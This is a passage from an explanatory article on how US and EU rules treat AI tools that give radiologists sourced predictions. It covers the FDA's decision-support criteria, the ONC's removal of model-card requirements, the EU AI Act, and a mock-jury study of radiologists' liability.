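Another example fails the fourth criterion despite its developer's general disclosures. The software analyzes a patient's record, including the latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and describes its purpose, users and outputs in the labelling. The FDA still classes it as a device for three reasons. The clinician can't tell which information from the record or the report the software used. She has no details about whether the development and validation data were independent, or about factors such as breast density and ethnicity. She also can't see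 which variables most influenced the recommendation.

The last of these objections comes closest to a demand for faithfulness, because it concerns what the output depended on. But the FDA does not recommend removing the listed variables to test whether they affected the output.

The FDA also wants recommendations to rest on inputs that "do not omit material information". This requirement addresses errors that citations can't reveal, but it is hard to meet for a language model that searches free text, and the guidance doesn't set an acceptable miss rate.

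The FDA recommends that software show the information most relevant to the decision first, with further detail available, to avoid overloading the reader. It also says some developers may need usability tests to find out whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. Such tests would be more informative if they included wrong recommendations.

### Why urgent uses fail

The FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It also argues that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently, citing a 2004 conference paper on time-critical decision support.

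The "haemorrhage risk high" warning would therefore probably count as a device when a radiologist uses it for an emergency scan, even though the software reads only the notes and both of its links are sound. The FDA makes a similar distinction for heart disease. It does not intend to enforce device rules for a tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from facts such as blood pressure and smoking, but it intends to regulate the same tool if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

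Covington points out that the FDA did not define "time-critical" when it moved the limit on such uses from the third criterion to the fourth. Commentary in the National Law Review warns that the term could cover many health care settings. Both are lawyers' readings of the guidance, not rulings on a product.

The FDA's rule depends on the software's purpose, not on how long its output takes to check. A radiologist can read the date of an operation and the status of a drug in a few seconds, which may be feasible even in an emergency. But a tool that is easy to check in a quiet reading room may go unchecked when six scans are waiting. Measuring how long checks take and how many wrong warnings readers catch would give a better basis for the rule than the word "urgent".

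A developer might remove the prediction and show only the operation note and the medication list. The FDA includes patient data summaries among the functions that can meet the third criterion, so this version would have a better chance of exemption. It could still fail the fourth if the developer marketed it for urgent decisions. Software that fails a criterion is not banned, but its developer has to follow the rules for devices.

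### Draft reports in late 2026

Software that drafts a report from an X-ray or CT scan analyses an image, so it is a device. Several companies have received an FDA breakthrough designation for products in this area. The designation is not approval, and a company can hold it long before it has permission to sell the product. According to Radiology Business' *Imaging artificial intelligence firm Harrison.ai scores FDA breakthrough device designations*, the programme is meant to speed up the development, assessment and review of new devices.

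Harrison.ai, an Australian company, announced in *Harrison.ai Redefines CT Imaging AI with Three FDA Breakthrough Designations* (2025) that it held three breakthrough designations for CT products. It separately described its draft-reporting software as "already in development". One of the designated products, a triage tool for obstructive hydrocephalus (a blockage that impairs fluid flow through the brain's ventricles), also has marketing authorisation, which Harrison.ai said only 13% of breakthrough devices had obtained. Neither the triage tool's designation nor its authorisation shows that the FDA has accepted the company's draft reports.

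The FDA's Breakthrough Device designations for draft reports came later. Cognita received one in March 2026 for a model that assesses chest X-rays and then produces report text. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) describes it as reportedly the first generative AI model in radiology to receive the designation, and gives a preliminary figure of an 18% improvement in efficiency. Aidoc (2026) announced on 25 June that First Read had also received the designation. The announcement covers draft text for chest X-rays, although Aidoc has also studied First Read on CT scans.

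An article from June, reproduced in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026), explains that the designation gives companies regular access to the FDA while the agency is still deciding how to regulate generative AI devices. One interviewee considered draft reports inevitable but worried that accepting mediocre ones would dilute radiologists' expertise.

This process could still lead to a requirement to link each sentence to a place in the image. Those links would help identify invented findings, but the FDA would also need evidence about missed ones.

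### Source attributes

Since January 2025, a separate American rule has required certified electronic record software that offers a predictive tool to give users access to 31 "source attributes" describing the tool itself. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies the software. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary, lists what the attributes cover, including who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it.

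A list of these attributes is often called a model card. It describes the model's origin, whereas the sources in a sourced prediction describe the evidence about one patient. A complete card for a haemorrhage tool might show that the developer tested the tool on few patients with recent brain surgery, but it could not show that a doctor stopped this patient's anticoagulant last month.

ONC has now decided to remove the model card requirement. Its original proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule, HTI-5, removes 14 but keeps the planned cut to model cards. It also ends the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The estimated saving of $1.55 billion is for the whole rule.

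The government published the final HTI-5 rule on 28 October 2026, and most of it takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by GAO, the federal audit office. The requirement for source attributes therefore remains in force until late December.

ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms falls under the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. According to the law firm Reed Smith's summary of the proposal, *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility.

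Low use at the bedside is weak evidence against the cards. A card changes little between patients, so a clinician who has read it once has little reason to open it again. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed removing the cards, and that some said the real readers were the hospital's safety, governance and purchasing teams. The low use also does not show that radiologists would ignore links to a patient's notes, which contain something new each time.

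The change will leave more to each hospital. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into purchase contracts, monitoring the tools locally and recording how often staff override them. It illustrates the value of such records with a Medicare pilot in which AI helped decide whether to approve treatment in advance. Records of both decisions in Texas showed that the AI approved 62% of requests and that the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them.

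Nonalgorithmic also argues that, for tools outside the FDA's review, the nondiscrimination rule is now the only federal minimum. That may slightly overstate the gap in federal oversight. A developer who wants to stay outside device regulation still has to meet the fourth criterion, and the FDA's recommendations for meeting it address many of the same topics, including training data and validation. But those recommendations are not binding, and the FDA does not review exempt software before it goes on sale.

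### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts more emphasis on the person using the output. It generally classes AI as high-risk when the AI is part of a medical device that needs an outside assessment, a category that includes much of the software that interprets scans. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing these systems can interpret the output, override it and remain aware of automation bias.

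Neither article specifies a link to a sentence or a box on an image. A developer could use such links to help show compliance, but it could also propose another form of explanation. The duty to make an output interpretable does not require the developer to prove that the explanation is faithful.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions with legal or similarly significant effects the right to a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. In a hospital, the affected person would be the patient. The right covers only uses on a separate list in the Act, which includes emergency patient triage but not medical devices in general. Whether triage includes software that moves a suspected haemorrhage to the top of a radiologist's worklist is open to interpretation.

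Most of these requirements do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the separate list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### A source that the radiologist overlooked

Unlike regulators, courts judge one radiologist's conduct in the care of one patient. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked members of the public to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Some read that an AI system had found the abnormality, some read that it had also missed it, and others read a version without AI.

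The mock jurors were more likely to side against the radiologist when the AI had found what she missed. Telling them the AI's error rates could reduce this effect, presumably because a radiologist has better reason to dismiss a warning from a system that often raises false alarms. This is evidence about how people react to a short written case. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other, and many lawsuits never reach a jury.

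The experiment did not test whether a recorded source would change the verdict, so this argument rests on reasoning, not evidence or settled law. Suppose the software warned of a haemorrhage and linked to the operation note and the medication list, and the radiologist opened neither. A lawyer for the patient could argue that the decisive fact was one click away. That would probably damage the radiologist's defence more than an unexplained warning, which she could have dismissed because it gave no reason.

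The same record could help a radiologist who did check the evidence. She might open the medication list, see that a doctor had stopped the drug, and write a line explaining why she disagreed with the prediction. Her lawyer could then show that she had exercised judgement, with stronger evidence than a log of clicks alone.

Hindsight complicates both cases. After a missed haemorrhage, everyone in the courtroom knows which unchecked claim mattered, but the screen may not have distinguished it from the others at the time. A fair record would therefore preserve the whole display as the radiologist saw it, including the order of the evidence, any warnings about missing data and the software's known error rate.

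Radiologists who fear such a record might also open every link just to show that they did, or follow doubtful warnings because overruling them feels legally risky. Following those warnings would increase unnecessary scans and treatment. A hospital could reduce that pressure by deciding in advance which sources it expects radiologists to open and giving them time to do so, but a court might not accept the hospital's policy as the standard of care.
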